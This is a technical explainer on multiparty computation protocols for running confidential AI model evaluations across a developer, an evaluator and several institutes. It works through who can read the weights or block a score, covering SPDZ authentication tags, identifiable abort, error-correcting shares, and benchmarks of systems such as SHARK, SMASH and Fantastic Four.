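One protocol for standard computations guarantees an output against any minority of malicious parties and protects secrets from any number of semi-honest ones. If the developer and the evaluator computed alongside the five institutes, there would be seven parties, and the protocol would tolerate three malicious parties or six semi-honest ones. Blocking an evaluation would then take four malicious parties (b = 4), and reading the weights would take all seven if they were semi-honest (r = 7), so b + r would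 be 11 instead of 8.

1. The parties run a protocol with abort that protects each input even if all the other parties collude. It outputs shares of the score, with tags that expose false shares. Any four of the seven can combine their shares, and three learn nothing from theirs.
2. If this succeeds, everyone sends their share to everyone else. A minority that withholds its shares at this point cannot block the score.
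3. If the first step aborts, the parties enter their original inputs into a different protocol, which guarantees an output as long as a majority is honest.

Semi-honest parties never stop early, so they never reach the third step. A malicious majority can reach that step by having one member stop during the first, and can then read all the inputs. The protocol therefore protects the weights from four semi-honest institutes, but not from a malicious majority willing to disrupt the run. Ishai and colleagues point out that a party who aborts may be identified and have a lot to lose. This might deter a well-known institute, but probably not an intruder who has taken over its server.

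They also looked for a protocol that would keep secrets from a malicious majority, and found an obstacle in a three-party game. A and C each hold a number from 0 to 2, and B should learn C's number only if it equals A's. Suppose A and B collude, follow the protocol until they can tell whether the numbers match, and then have A go silent. B and C must still finish, but they may not yet have enough information about A's number to use it, so they sometimes finish with a different one. B then gets a second guess at C's number. The proof requires this information to increase noticeably in some round, so it only rules out protocols with a constant number of rounds. *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation*, a combined paper with Katz from 2010, ruled out a general protocol with the best possible security in both settings.

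The parties can get a weaker guarantee by expelling whoever caused the abort and repeating the first step instead of moving to the third. A malicious majority of t parties can then see up to t + 1 outputs and change its inputs each time. This reveals nothing extra about how the honest parties voted in a vote count, but in an AI evaluation each repetition could reveal a score on a different test. A few more scores would presumably reveal little about billions of weights, but unfair restarts also let a colluding developer switch models between runs.

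### Secrets that never arrive

The inequality does not apply to the standard protocol because the developer keeps the weights until they are needed. This also lets the developer refuse to enter them, in which case guaranteed output delivery yields only the score of a default model.

That score can look like a real one. Suppose each test question has four possible answers and the default model, with all its weights at zero, rates them equally. If the program breaks ties by choosing the first answer, and the correct answers are spread evenly across the four positions, the model will get about 25% of the questions right. An evaluator who sees that score might conclude that the developer had submitted a weak model rather than no model at all.

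The parties can avoid this mistake by choosing a special value as the default and agreeing that the function will output "no model submitted" when it receives that value. The evaluator is then guaranteed either a score for weights the developer entered or a message that the developer entered none. The same approach works for a missing test set. This prevents a misleading score, but the developer can still block the evaluation.

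### Depositing the weights in advance

To end that veto, the developer can send shares of the weights to the institutes before the evaluation, for example when signing the contract. If five institutes hold shares with t = 2 and use a protocol that guarantees an output against two cheats, they can run the evaluation after the developer has disconnected. The evaluator can give up its own veto by depositing shares of the questions. (Checking that the developer has deposited the right weights is a separate problem.)

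Depositing turns the evaluation into a reactive computation, because the institutes store a secret in one stage and use it in another. The inequality therefore applies in full, and if the developer keeps r at 5, every institute can now block the evaluation.

The developer also has to trust the institutes in ways that a single supervised run wouldn't require. Any three institutes can rebuild the weights until enough of them delete their shares, and the developer cannot verify a deletion from outside. Three institutes could also run tests that the developer never agreed to. An intruder also has more time to steal shares, and could take one institute's in March and another's in June.

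The institutes can make stolen shares outdated by adding fresh shares of zero to the ones they hold. In the earlier example, the line 7 + 3x modulo 11 gave holders 1 and 2 the shares 10 and 2. If the holders add shares of the line 4x, which is 0 at x = 0, the secret is still 7 but their shares become 3 and 10. An intruder with holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would have two 10s, draw a flat line through them and wrongly conclude that the secret is 10. Each holder contributes its own random line of this kind so that no single holder knows the total change. The holders have to delete their old shares, and refreshing does not protect against three institutes that collude.

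A deposit covers only one version of a model. A developer that releases a new version every few months can regain its veto by not depositing the next one, unless a contract or law requires a deposit before each release.

### Others who can stop the run

Counting institutes is not enough, because an evaluation may depend on people who hold no shares.

| Who can stop it | How | How to remove the veto |
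|---|---|---|
| The developer or the evaluator | Never submits the weights or the questions | Deposit shares in advance |
| The supplier of preprocessing material | Stops sending multiplication triples | Store enough for the whole run beforehand, or have the institutes generate them with a protocol that one of them cannot block |
| A cloud or network company | Shuts down servers or cuts connections | Spread the institutes over several companies |
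| Whoever signs the software | Refuses to approve the program or an urgent fix | Fix the program before the deposit, and let several institutes approve changes |
| The only output party | Receives the score and keeps it secret | Send the score to several parties |

Some of these people may also be able to read the weights. A supplier that knows the triples needs only one institute's help to read the weights, as with CrypTen's trusted third party. When r is 3, a cloud company that can inspect the memory of three institutes' servers can rebuild the weights by itself. Secure hardware is the usual defence against such inspection, but whoever hosts the machine can still switch it off. This matters for the double-blind evaluations that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced for Google DeepMind.

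A stored supply of triples also has to cover any reruns, since the institutes can safely use each triple only once.

If half or more of the parties may be corrupt, general protocols cannot prevent a party from seeing the score and then blocking the others from getting it. But Ishai and colleagues note that a protocol can limit this abuse to cases in which one designated party is corrupt. The evaluator is a natural choice for that role. A developer colluding with some of the institutes could still block the run, but unless the evaluator helped, it would have to do so before learning the score. The evaluator could still suppress a score it disliked, though this is perhaps a smaller worry if its job is to find and report problems.

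### Whether the owner of a secret should keep a veto

A developer has legitimate reasons to want a veto. It may have agreed to one test but have good reason to object to another. It may also discover partway through a run that an intruder has broken into two of the institutes, and want to stop the run before the intruder reaches a third.

The evaluator may also need a veto, because its questions can be dangerous too. Scale AI worked with a US government centre for AI standards to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. A Scale executive says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that it was important for models never to have seen the data. The owner of such a test would want to withdraw it if it doubted the institutes' security.

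The argument against a veto is that an owner can use it to suppress findings. Leading AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that this access produces useful results. If a developer can stop any run that is going badly, the completed runs will make its models look safer than they are, even if every published score is correct. To interpret those scores, readers would need to know how many runs the developer had stopped and roughly when.

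Secrecy about safety testing has already drawn this kind of criticism. In August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish its framework for voluntary testing. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, then argued that evaluations exist to give the public an independent check on a developer's claims. It accepted that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but said they could restrict only those details without hiding the whole process.

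The timing of a veto matters more than whether one exists. A developer that can withdraw until the run starts keeps its right to consent but can't use it to hide a score, because there is no score yet, though the developer may have a good guess from its own tests. The institutes can hold the power to stop the run in an emergency. If b is 3, three institutes that see evidence of a theft can halt the run by refusing to continue, while the developer has to persuade them that the danger is real. Halting doesn't recover shares that an intruder has already taken, so it helps only if the intruder has fewer than three.

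### Counting the five institutes

Under the inequality, the developer and the evaluator have three sensible ways to divide the power among five institutes. To compare them, suppose each institute has a 1% chance of an intruder stealing its shares and a 5% chance of being unavailable when the evaluation runs, and that these events are independent. The percentages are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

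| Design | Groups that can just read | Groups that can just block | Chance that the weights leak | Chance of no score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5, b = 1 | All five together | Any of 5 single institutes | 1 in 10 billion | 23% |
| r = 4, b = 2 | Any of 5 groups of four | Any of 10 pairs | 1 in 20 million | 2.3% |
| r = 3, b = 3 | Any of 10 groups of three | Any of 10 groups of three | 1 in 100,000 | 0.12% |

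The independence assumption favors the first design most. All five institutes probably run the same software, and if there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flaw exposes all of them, the chance of a leak is about 1 in 1,000 in every row. The extra secrecy in the first two designs then hardly matters, while the differences in availability remain large. A shared fault could also stop all five institutes, but that would affect every design. Deliberate blocking is also easier in the first design, where a developer that wants to suppress a score needs one sympathetic institute, compared with three in the last.

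The developer and the evaluator choose r = 3 and b = 3, and the institutes exchange signature keys beforehand so that they can broadcast. Either owner can block the evaluation by submitting nothing, but neither can block it once the deposits are complete, provided that the institutes have enough preprocessing material and have already approved the program.

Three of the five institutes rent servers from the same cloud company, so that company can block the evaluation alone and, if it can inspect the servers' memory, can also read the weights. One of the three moves to a different company, which leaves the first company with access to only two sets of shares. At the end, all five institutes send their shares of the score to both the developer and the evaluator. After the deposits, blocking the score now takes either three institutes or the first cloud company and one institute that doesn't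 use its servers. The same combinations can read the weights.

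## Protocols that stop when they detect cheating

If only the developer and the evaluator compute the score, general protocols offer them at most security with abort. A larger group may choose this weaker guarantee deliberately, for example because the developer requires that the weights be readable only if all five institutes cooperate (r = 5, b = 1).

Protecting against a dishonest majority adds a lot of overhead, so parties who can accept an honest-majority assumption should probably use a different protocol. *Don’t Eject the Impostor* (Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues, 2024) studied a service provider that follows the rules and a client that may not. Adding a third computing party, which also follows the rules, cut communication by a factor of 14 to 60 compared with an earlier two-party system. An abort does less harm when the parties can try again the next day than when a product release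 is waiting for the score.

The best-known protocol of this kind is SPDZ, introduced in 2012 and named after the initials of its four inventors. SPDZ and its successors protect the inputs even if all but one of the parties collude and break the rules, as Baum, Melissaris and colleagues explain in *Cheater Identification on a Budget*.

### Tagging every share

With plain additive shares, an institute that added 1 to a published difference could turn a product of 60 into 63 without anyone noticing. SPDZ prevents this by attaching a *tag* to every secret, equal to the secret multiplied by a random key. The parties hold the secret, the key and the tag only as shares.

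Suppose the developer and the evaluator work modulo 101 with a key of 17 and a secret value of 20. The tag is 17 × 20 = 340, which is 37 modulo 101.

1. Each announces its share of the value. The shares add up to 13 + 7 = 20.
2. Each multiplies the announced total by its share of the key and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. The developer gets 30 − 20 × 5 = −70, or 31 modulo 101. The evaluator gets 7 − 20 × 12 = −233, or 70.
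3. Each commits to its result, as if in a sealed envelope, and they open the envelopes together. If the results add up to 0 modulo 101, they accept the value. Otherwise they abort.

| | Developer | Evaluator | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the key | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Share of the value | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Share of the tag | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Check result if they open 20 | 31 | 70 | 0 |
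| Check result if they open 21 | 26 | 58 | 84 |

The last row shows what happens if the evaluator announces 8 instead of 7 as its share of the value. The check comes to 84, so the developer rejects the value 21.

The evaluator would have had to put 75 in its envelope instead of 58 to avoid detection. The difference is 17, which is the key, and the evaluator knows only one share of it. In general, a cheater who changes the value by a nonzero δ and its own check result by ε gets a total of ε − 17δ, where 17 is the key. For any choice of δ and ε, exactly one possible key would make this total 0. All 101 keys look equally likely to the cheater, so its chance of escaping detection is 1 in 101, whatever the size of δ. Without the envelopes, the evaluator could wait to see the developer's 26 and then answer with 75, which makes the total 0 without any guessing.

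A failed check reveals the key. The evaluator knows that it lied by 1, and 84 is −17 modulo 101, so it can work out that the key is 17. After a failure, the parties therefore have to discard the key and everything they tagged with it.

A chance of 1 in 101 is far too high for a real evaluation, but a larger modulus p lowers it. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) and *VerifyML* (2022), two systems that use this kind of tag for neural networks, both put the chance at no more than 2^(−⌊log₂ p⌋), which is 1 in 64 for p = 101, slightly looser than the exact figure. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, use the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, for which a guess at the key succeeds about once in 2.3 quintillion attempts. They also give every value three tags under independent keys, and they put a cheater's chance of escaping detection at about 2⁻¹⁴⁸, even over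 four billion batches of checks.

Ordinary processors are faster at arithmetic modulo a power of two, but Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* that the simple tags fail there. Modulo 16, for example, a cheater can add 8 to a value. The correct tag changes by 8 times the key, which is 0 modulo 16 whenever the key is even, so the cheater goes undetected half the time. Wang and colleagues solve this by computing with s extra bits. With s = 40, they bound the chance that a cheater goes undetected at 2⁻³⁴, or about 1 in 17 billion.

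Who picks the key depends on who might cheat. *VerifyML*, which tests whether a model treats groups of people fairly, assumes that only the model's owner might cheat, so the other party picks the key and gives the owner a share of it. *SIMC 2.0* assumes that only the client might cheat, so the server picks the key. A developer and an evaluator who suspect each other have to generate the key jointly, so that neither ever knows it.

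### Carrying the tags through a computation

Tags stay correct when the parties compute on the secrets. To add two secrets, the parties also add the tag shares, which gives a correct tag for the sum. For a Beaver multiplication, they need triples that already have tags, and they check the two differences they publish.

Making those triples without a trusted supplier takes the most computing resources. The parties can use homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, or *oblivious transfer*, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver takes one without the sender learning which. A cheater may corrupt a triple, producing (4, 9, 37) for example, so the parties test one triple by "sacrificing" a second, which they cannot reuse. They use the second triple to multiply the first triple's a and b, subtract the first triple's c, and open only the result, which should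 be 0. The real test includes a random factor so that a cheater cannot make errors in the two triples cancel.

Running a neural network requires a very large number of openings, so the parties check them in batches. They multiply each check by a random number, add the results and test the total. They must not draw the random numbers until the openings are final. If the evaluator knew that two openings would get the numbers 3 and 5, it could add 5 to the first value and subtract 3 from the second, and the errors would cancel, since 3 × 5 − 5 × 3 = 0. Xue and colleagues' design therefore freezes the exact data each side has submitted before the parties draw any random numbers.

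### When an abort reveals a secret

An abort can leak information even if nobody sees an output. Suppose an evaluator and a developer multiply a secret value of 20 by a secret bit, using a badly designed protocol that checks only the product. The evaluator adds 1 to its share of the value. If the bit is 0, the product is still 0 and the run continues. If the bit is 1, the product is 21 instead of 20 and the run aborts. The evaluator therefore learns the bit from whether the run aborts. Cryptographers call this *selective failure*.

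In a neural network, the bit might record whether a particular neuron is active for a particular question. Since this depends on the weights, an evaluator who wrote the question could learn something about the weights from the bit. By restarting after each abort, the evaluator could collect such bits one at a time. Brüggemann and colleagues also warn that a malicious client can learn a model's weights if the parties use a protocol designed only for semi-honest behaviour.

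SPDZ avoids the problem by checking the value as it enters the multiplication. The parties publish the value minus a random mask, and the evaluator's lie changes that public number by 1 whatever the secret bit is. The check comes to −17 in both cases, so the run aborts unless the evaluator guesses the key, and the evaluator learns only that it cheated. The general rule is that the chance of an abort may depend on the lie and the random key, but not on anyone's input.

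The parties can postpone the checks without breaking this rule, because fresh random masks hide every number that they publish along the way. The score has no mask. They must therefore complete all the earlier checks before they open it, and then check the opened score against its own tag. (None of this stops a developer who sees a bad score from aborting at that point.)

Complaints during preprocessing can also leak information. In an oblivious transfer, a malicious sender can corrupt one of its two messages and learn which one the receiver chose from whether the receiver complains. The choice belongs to a random triple rather than to the weights, which limits the damage, but a party that knew enough about a triple could later unmask a weight. MASCOT, a widely used method for generating SPDZ's triples, randomly combines several triples into one so that knowing a few bits of the originals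 doesn't help.

### Finding out who cheated

A check total of 84 shows that somebody lied but not who. With two parties, the honest one knows the other cheated, although it may not be able to prove this to a court. With five institutes, four honest ones may not know which of the others cheated unless the protocol provides identifiable abort. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas (2015) set out to study such protocols systematically in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*.

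Cohen, Doerner and colleagues accept in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release* that small, closed groups can sometimes do without identifiable abort and investigate by other means. Five institutes under contract might count as such a group. But an investigator who collected complete logs from all five would have every share of the weights, so the investigation could cause the leak that the protocol was meant to prevent. The institutes need a way to identify the cheater without revealing the weights.

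The protocol that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published in 1987 detects cheating by requiring each party to prove that its messages are correct. A party that cannot do so is identified as the cheater. This method works for any computation, but it is slow, and later researchers have mostly tried to avoid such proofs.

A more efficient method is to replay the run. Each party commits to all its random numbers before preprocessing starts and signs every message it sends. If preprocessing aborts, everyone reveals their random numbers. Each party can then rerun the others' programs and find the first signed message that doesn't match the rerun. Revealing the random numbers is harmless at this stage because they are unrelated to the weights or the questions and nobody will use them again.

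The replay becomes risky if the cheater aborts after seeing the output. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas avoid this by having the parties first compute signed shares of the output and then broadcast them. If the run aborts before the broadcast, no one has learned the output yet, so the parties can replay the run. If it aborts during the broadcast, the party whose signature doesn't verify is the cheater, and nobody has to open anything. The drawback is that the underlying oblivious transfer must be secure against an adversary who chooses which parties to corrupt while the protocol is running, which is an unusually demanding requirement.

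Cohen and colleagues avoid that requirement using *vindicating release*. After an abort, parties open selected earlier commitments in a prescribed order so that honest parties can show they did not cheat. In their version of oblivious transfer, for example, the sender can open both of its messages to everyone. The other parties can then see whether the sender spoiled either message, and the receiver's choice stays secret.

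Once the weights and questions are in use, the parties cannot do a full replay because it would expose them. Baum, Melissaris and colleagues observed that opening the keys is enough, provided each pair of parties has its own. Suppose institute 2 holds a share of 7, and institute 4 holds a private pair of key numbers, 17 and 40. Institute 2 also holds the matching tag, 17 × 7 + 40 = 159, which is 58 modulo 101. If institute 2 later announces that its share is 8 and shows the tag 58, institute 4 will object, because the tag for 8 would be 75.

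At this point the other three institutes can't tell whether institute 2 or institute 4 is lying. Institute 4 now opens its key numbers, which it committed to during preprocessing, so that anyone can repeat the sum. If institute 2 had told the truth, the same sum would have shown that institute 4's objection was false. The keys are used only to catch forgeries, so opening them after the run doesn't reveal the weights.

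Identifying the cheater now adds much less overhead than it used to. Cohen and colleagues calculate that including it in the preprocessing increases the data sent by roughly 50% and adds three rounds of messages if nobody aborts, or roughly 100% and six rounds if someone does. Baum, Melissaris and colleagues start from a different protocol and, with n parties, add 2(n − 1) numbers per party for each multiplication in the preprocessing, or eight numbers for five institutes. Their later phase, in which the parties compute on the real inputs, also takes more work, by a factor that grows with the number of parties. Both groups derived their estimates from formulas, not from running a neural network.

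### What the honest parties can do next

The institutes can expel the cheater and start again. With r = 5, the other four cannot use their shares without the expelled institute's, so the developer has to split the weights again, this time into four shares, and the evaluator has to do the same with its questions. The institutes also need a new key and new triples.

Every expulsion also makes the weights easier to steal. After the first expulsion, the four remaining institutes can read the weights together, and after the fourth, the last institute would hold them outright. The developer should therefore set in advance a minimum number of institutes required for a restart. The owners also have to enter the same inputs as before, because an unfair restart could otherwise allow a switch of models.

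Expulsion isn't always necessary. Cohen and colleagues apply their technique to digital signatures where several parties share the signing key. If someone cheats, that attempt to sign fails and the others learn who did it, but the group keeps its key and can try again, even with the same member. If the group couldn't retry, one cheater could make the key permanently useless. Institutes that store a developer's weights face a similar danger, and might prefer to warn a member the first time, especially since a power cut can look like sabotage.

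With only two parties, expulsion ends the evaluation, and the remaining remedy is to complain to an outsider such as an arbitrator or a court. The outsider needs evidence it can check without having taken part. The signed messages help, since a party cannot deny sending something it signed. Baum, Orsini and colleagues built such outside checking into the protocol itself in *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability*, though their method works on single bits and has substantial overhead. The contract should specify in advance what happens if a party is found guilty. It might require the guilty party to pay for the failed run, or allow the other party to publish that it cheated.

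### SHARK and the need for a dealer

Several systems apply these ideas to neural networks. *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match for a developer and an evaluator working without a third party. It is a two-party system that is secure against a malicious participant and, like other general two-party protocols, provides security with abort.

*SHARK* uses *function secret sharing*, in which the parties hold shares of a function as well as shares of a number. This speeds up comparisons, which are slow with ordinary shares. Suppose the parties want to know whether a secret number, 20, is negative. A dealer has already picked a random mask, 30, and given each party a share of the mask and a key for the question "is the input minus 30 negative?" The parties reveal only the masked number, 20 + 30 = 50. Each applies its key to 50 and gets a share of the answer. Neither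 key reveals the mask by itself, and the comparison takes one round of communication. *SHARK* authenticates the keys so that a cheater can't alter the result undetected.

Like a Beaver triple, each key can be used only once. Xue and colleagues estimated the resulting data transfer and running time for BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, by modelling a protocol of *SHARK*'s type rather than running *SHARK* itself. In their estimate, the dealer has to deliver 37.6 gigabytes of material for each query, and the query takes 43.9 seconds on a local network, including 37.6 seconds for the delivery. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions with one query each would take about 12 hours and require 37.6 terabytes of material.

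In *LightShark*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026) have since used a more compact kind of key to reduce running time and communication. They report that it runs 1.49 to 2.69 times as fast as *SHARK*, with two-thirds less communication for BERT-Base. They also tested a GPT model and VGG-16, an image classifier.

The dealer is a bigger obstacle than the speed for two organisations that want to work without a third party. Like CrypTen's supplier of triples, the dealer knows the masks, so it could help the evaluator read the weights. It can also block the evaluation by withholding what it supplies.

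Xue and colleagues propose replacing the dealer with a protected module next to each party's graphics processor. In their model, this cuts the BERT-Base query to 3.83 seconds and the delivered material to less than a megabyte. The parties then have to trust the modules, which have access to the inputs, and a cheater can still abort after learning the output.

If two organisations have to find a third one anyway, they could also ask it to take part in the computation. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, a three-party system that protects against malicious behaviour. They report that, once preprocessing is complete, it runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as leading systems that protect only against semi-honest parties, and sometimes faster.

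### SMASH and larger groups

A developer may want the weights to be unreadable unless all of five or ten institutes cooperate. In many maliciously secure protocols, however, the communication needed for comparisons and other nonlinear steps grows with the square of the number of parties, so going from two institutes to five multiplies it by 6.25.

*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for language models in which communication grows only in proportion to the number of parties, so the same increase in parties multiplies it by 2.5. The system works for any number of parties and combines ordinary shares for additions and multiplications with shares of single bits for other operations. Short cryptographic proofs guard against cheating in the nonlinear steps. Lv and colleagues report that it runs up to 18.9 times as fast as existing frameworks, with up to 103 times less communication.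 The frameworks they compared include MP-SPDZ, a standard collection of MPC protocols.

These are best cases, and the abstract omits the model sizes and the number of malicious parties that *SMASH* tolerates. Because "maliciously secure" is not a complete guarantee, a developer would have to confirm before choosing the system that it keeps the weights secret when all but one of the institutes collude. An evaluator would want to know whether an abort identifies anyone.

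### A helper that makes aborting unprofitable

Wang and colleagues' system has n computing parties, of which n − 1 may be malicious, and one *helper*, which has no input and receives no output. The helper must follow the protocol and must not collude with any of the parties. Under these assumptions, the system provides fairness, not just security with abort.

The helper achieves this by keeping the last mask. At the end of a run, all the parties know the sum of the score and a random number, the mask, which only the helper knows outright. The parties then check their tags, and if the check passes, the helper sends the information needed to remove the mask, so everyone gets the score. If the check fails, or if somebody stops beforehand, nobody gets the score. Cleve's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies when any of the parties might be malicious, and this protocol assumes that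 the helper isn't.

Any single party, or the helper, can still block the run by stopping before the release. The helper and any one party can together read everything, including the weights, because every party sees the masked values and the helper knows all the masks. Without the helper, all n parties would have to collude to read the weights. The developer therefore needs a high degree of trust in the helper, even if there are ten computing parties.

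In two-party tests, Wang and colleagues ran LeNet and AlexNet, image classifiers from 1998 and 2012. LeNet took 0.69 seconds to classify a handwritten digit over a local network, not counting preprocessing. AlexNet, which has roughly 60 million parameters in its original form, took 62 seconds for an image from ImageNet, or 113 seconds over a slower long-distance connection. Two earlier systems, which assume no helper and guarantee only that the protocol stops when it detects cheating, took 324 and 417 seconds on the local network. Wang and colleagues leave transformers, the networks behind today's language models, for future work.

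Part of the speed comes from changing the model. AlexNet and LeNet use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Wang and colleagues replace ReLU with a polynomial that is close to it only between −7 and 7. For an input of 20, ReLU gives 20 and the polynomial gives about −138. So they retrain the model, using the original as a teacher, to keep the polynomial's inputs within that range. The retrained model's accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the original's.

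Such a small difference is probably acceptable for a company that sells image recognition. It could matter more to an evaluator, because the score measures the retrained copy rather than the model that the developer's customers use. Two models with nearly the same average accuracy can still behave differently on the rare, dangerous requests that matter in a safety test. The evaluator would need separate evidence that the copy behaves like the original on those requests, and getting it may require running the original on the secret questions after all.

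## Protocols that finish when parties cheat or drop out

A protocol can finish even if someone cheats, provided the honest parties hold enough spare information to repair the damage. Shamir's scheme provides some spare information automatically. In the earlier example, the line 7 + 3x modulo 11 hides the secret 7 and gives holders 1 to 4 the shares 10, 2, 5 and 8. Suppose all four announce their shares to rebuild the secret, but holder 3 announces 9 instead of 5. The points of holders 1, 2 and 4 still lie on one line, and no other three points do. If at most one holder is lying, it must be holder 3, so the others ignore the 9 and recover the 7.

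With only three holders, the same lie prevents them from recovering the secret. Any two points determine a line, so each pair of holders computes a different candidate for the secret, and the holders can't tell which is correct.

| Holders believed | Line through their points | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 + 3x | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 + 5x | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 + 7x | 10 |

Each candidate would be right if the remaining holder were the liar. The holders have no reason to prefer 7 based on the numbers alone, so they have to abort.

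### Correcting false shares

Suppose n holders announce shares from a polynomial of degree at most t, and up to e of the shares are false. If two different polynomials each matched all but e of the shares, they would match each other in at least n − 2e places. But different polynomials of degree at most t can match in at most t places. Only one polynomial therefore fits if n − 2e is greater than t, or

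n ≥ t + 2e + 1.

To withstand t liars, a protocol needs this to hold for e = t, which gives n ≥ 3t + 1. Shamir shares form a Reed–Solomon code, the kind of error-correcting code used on compact discs, so fast methods can correct the false shares without trying every combination, which would be slow in a large group.

A missing share does half as much harm as a false one, because everyone can see which share is missing. Five institutes with t = 2 can rebuild a secret if two shares are missing or one is false, but not if one is missing and another is false. If two shares are false, the institutes can detect the error but cannot correct it.

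Adding tags to every share, which the other institutes can check with private keys, solves this problem. A false share fails the check and does no more harm than a missing one. Five institutes can then do without any two shares, and the three holders above can reject the 9 and recover the 7. Tags raise the number of cheats that a protocol can withstand from just under a third of the parties to just under half, though a cheat still has a tiny chance of forging a tag.

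### Checking that the shares fit together

Error correction works only if the original shares all lay on one polynomial. A developer that wanted to sabotage its own evaluation could deal shares from several polynomials. The result would then depend on which shares arrived first, and the institutes might blame one another. *Verifiable secret sharing* prevents this by letting the holders check, without revealing the secret, that their shares lie on one polynomial.

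In one version, the developer sends each holder a line instead of a single number. To share the secret 7 among four holders, one of whom may be corrupt, it might choose the formula

7 + 3x + 3y + 2xy (modulo 11),

with the 3 and the 2 drawn at random. Holder 1 gets the line that results from setting x = 1, holder 2 the line for x = 2, and so on.

| Holder | Line | Value at y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 | y = 4 |
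|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 5y | 4 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 + 7y | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 + 9y | 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 + 0y | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The values at y = 0 are the familiar shares 10, 2, 5 and 8. Because swapping x and y leaves the formula unchanged, holder 1's value at 3 must equal holder 3's value at 1, and likewise for every other pair. Each pair compares its two numbers privately. A single holder still learns nothing about the secret, since its line gives it only two equations for three unknown numbers.

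If the developer sends holder 3 the line 9 + 9y instead, holder 3's values don't match the other holders' values, so holder 3 complains and the developer has to publish holder 3's line. If the published line fits the others, holder 3 adopts it. If it doesn't, other holders object too, and once more than t of them have objected, the institutes reject the deposit. Publishing the line leaks nothing, because either the developer is corrupt and could publish anything, or holder 3 is corrupt and already had the line.

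With billions of weights, the institutes would use random multipliers to combine many checks into one. If the check passes, they hold shares of one definite set of weights, though it could still belong to the wrong model.

### Checking the multiplications

Multiplication is harder to protect. With five institutes and t = 2, the products lie on a curve of degree 4, which takes all five points to determine, so none can be missing or wrong. Goyal, Song and Zhu solve this problem in *Guaranteed Output Delivery Comes Free in Honest Majority MPC* (2020) for any minority of malicious parties, if the parties have a broadcast channel.

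The parties multiply first and check the products later. This is safe because a cheating party in the underlying protocol can add errors to the products but learns nothing about the secrets before the parties open the output. The check reduces a very large number of multiplications to a single one that the parties must verify.

1. The parties multiply each claimed product by a random factor and add up the results. A million separate checks become a single check on a long sum of products. If any product is wrong, the sum is almost certainly wrong too.
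2. They cut the sum into two halves and compute the total of one half, which gives them the other by subtraction. This takes no more communication than one ordinary multiplication, because each party adds up its own products before sending anything.
3. They draw a line through each pair of corresponding numbers in the two halves and evaluate all the lines at a random point. This produces a new sum of half the length, and an error in either half almost certainly carries over to it.
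4. After 20 rounds of halving, a million multiplications have become one. The parties mix in a random multiplication to hide the secrets, open the result and check it.

If this last check fails, the parties publish the messages from the combined multiplication. These reveal either a cheating party or two parties whose accounts contradict each other, at least one of whom must be corrupt. In later steps, the parties arrange the random shares so that those two cannot repeat the dispute. Each failure therefore exposes a new cheating party or a new pair in conflict, so cheating can cause only a limited number of failures.

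Goyal and colleagues divide the computation into segments, so the parties repeat only the one that failed. The four remaining institutes are still one point short, because it takes five to determine the curve. They solve this by changing the shares, without changing the secret, so that the expelled institute's share is 0. They then know its point without asking for it.

If nobody cheats, each party sends an average of 5.5 numbers per multiplication, about the same as in the best protocol for semi-honest parties. Once the parties identify a cheat, this rises to at most 7.5, or 36% more. These figures exclude overhead that does not depend on the size of the computation, and they measure communication rather than running time. Still, they suggest that five institutes can have r = 3 and b = 3, the best combination for guaranteed output delivery, without much extra communication.

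### Systems for three and four parties

Researchers building such systems for machine learning have concentrated on three or four computing parties, of which at most one may be corrupt. They usually call guaranteed output delivery "robustness". Early examples are FLASH (2020) and SWIFT (2021). *MPCLeague* (Suresh, 2021) brings together SWIFT, the four-party system Tetrad and two other systems that assume semi-honest parties.

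Suresh reports that robustness adds little communication. SWIFT's three-party version sends 6 numbers per multiplication, compared with 21 in an earlier system that offered only security with abort. Most of that improvement must come from better design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of robustness. Tetrad offers a closer comparison, since its fair version sends 5 numbers per multiplication and Suresh extends it to a robust version "without inflating the costs".

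Dalskov, Escudero and Keller explain in *Fantastic Four* (2021) how a fourth party makes cheating easier to detect. They split a secret into four pieces that add up to it and give each party every piece but one. For the secret 20 modulo 101, the pieces might be 35, 80, 12 and 95. Institute 1 gets all except the 35, institute 2 all except the 80, and so on. Every step of a multiplication uses numbers that at least two institutes know, so when one of them sends a result to a third institute, another can confirm it.

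Any two of the four institutes can pool their pieces and read the secret. In the earlier inequality, r and b are both 2, the same as for three institutes, although four institutes could in principle have r = 3 and b = 2. The fourth institute therefore makes the computation faster but no more secret. Dalskov and colleagues measured the speedup by training networks to recognise handwritten digits. The table shows how many seconds one pass through 60,000 images took.

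| Layers in the network | Three parties, semi-honest | Four parties, one malicious | Three parties, one malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 22.1 | 92.7 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 451.5 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 51.1 | 573.7 |

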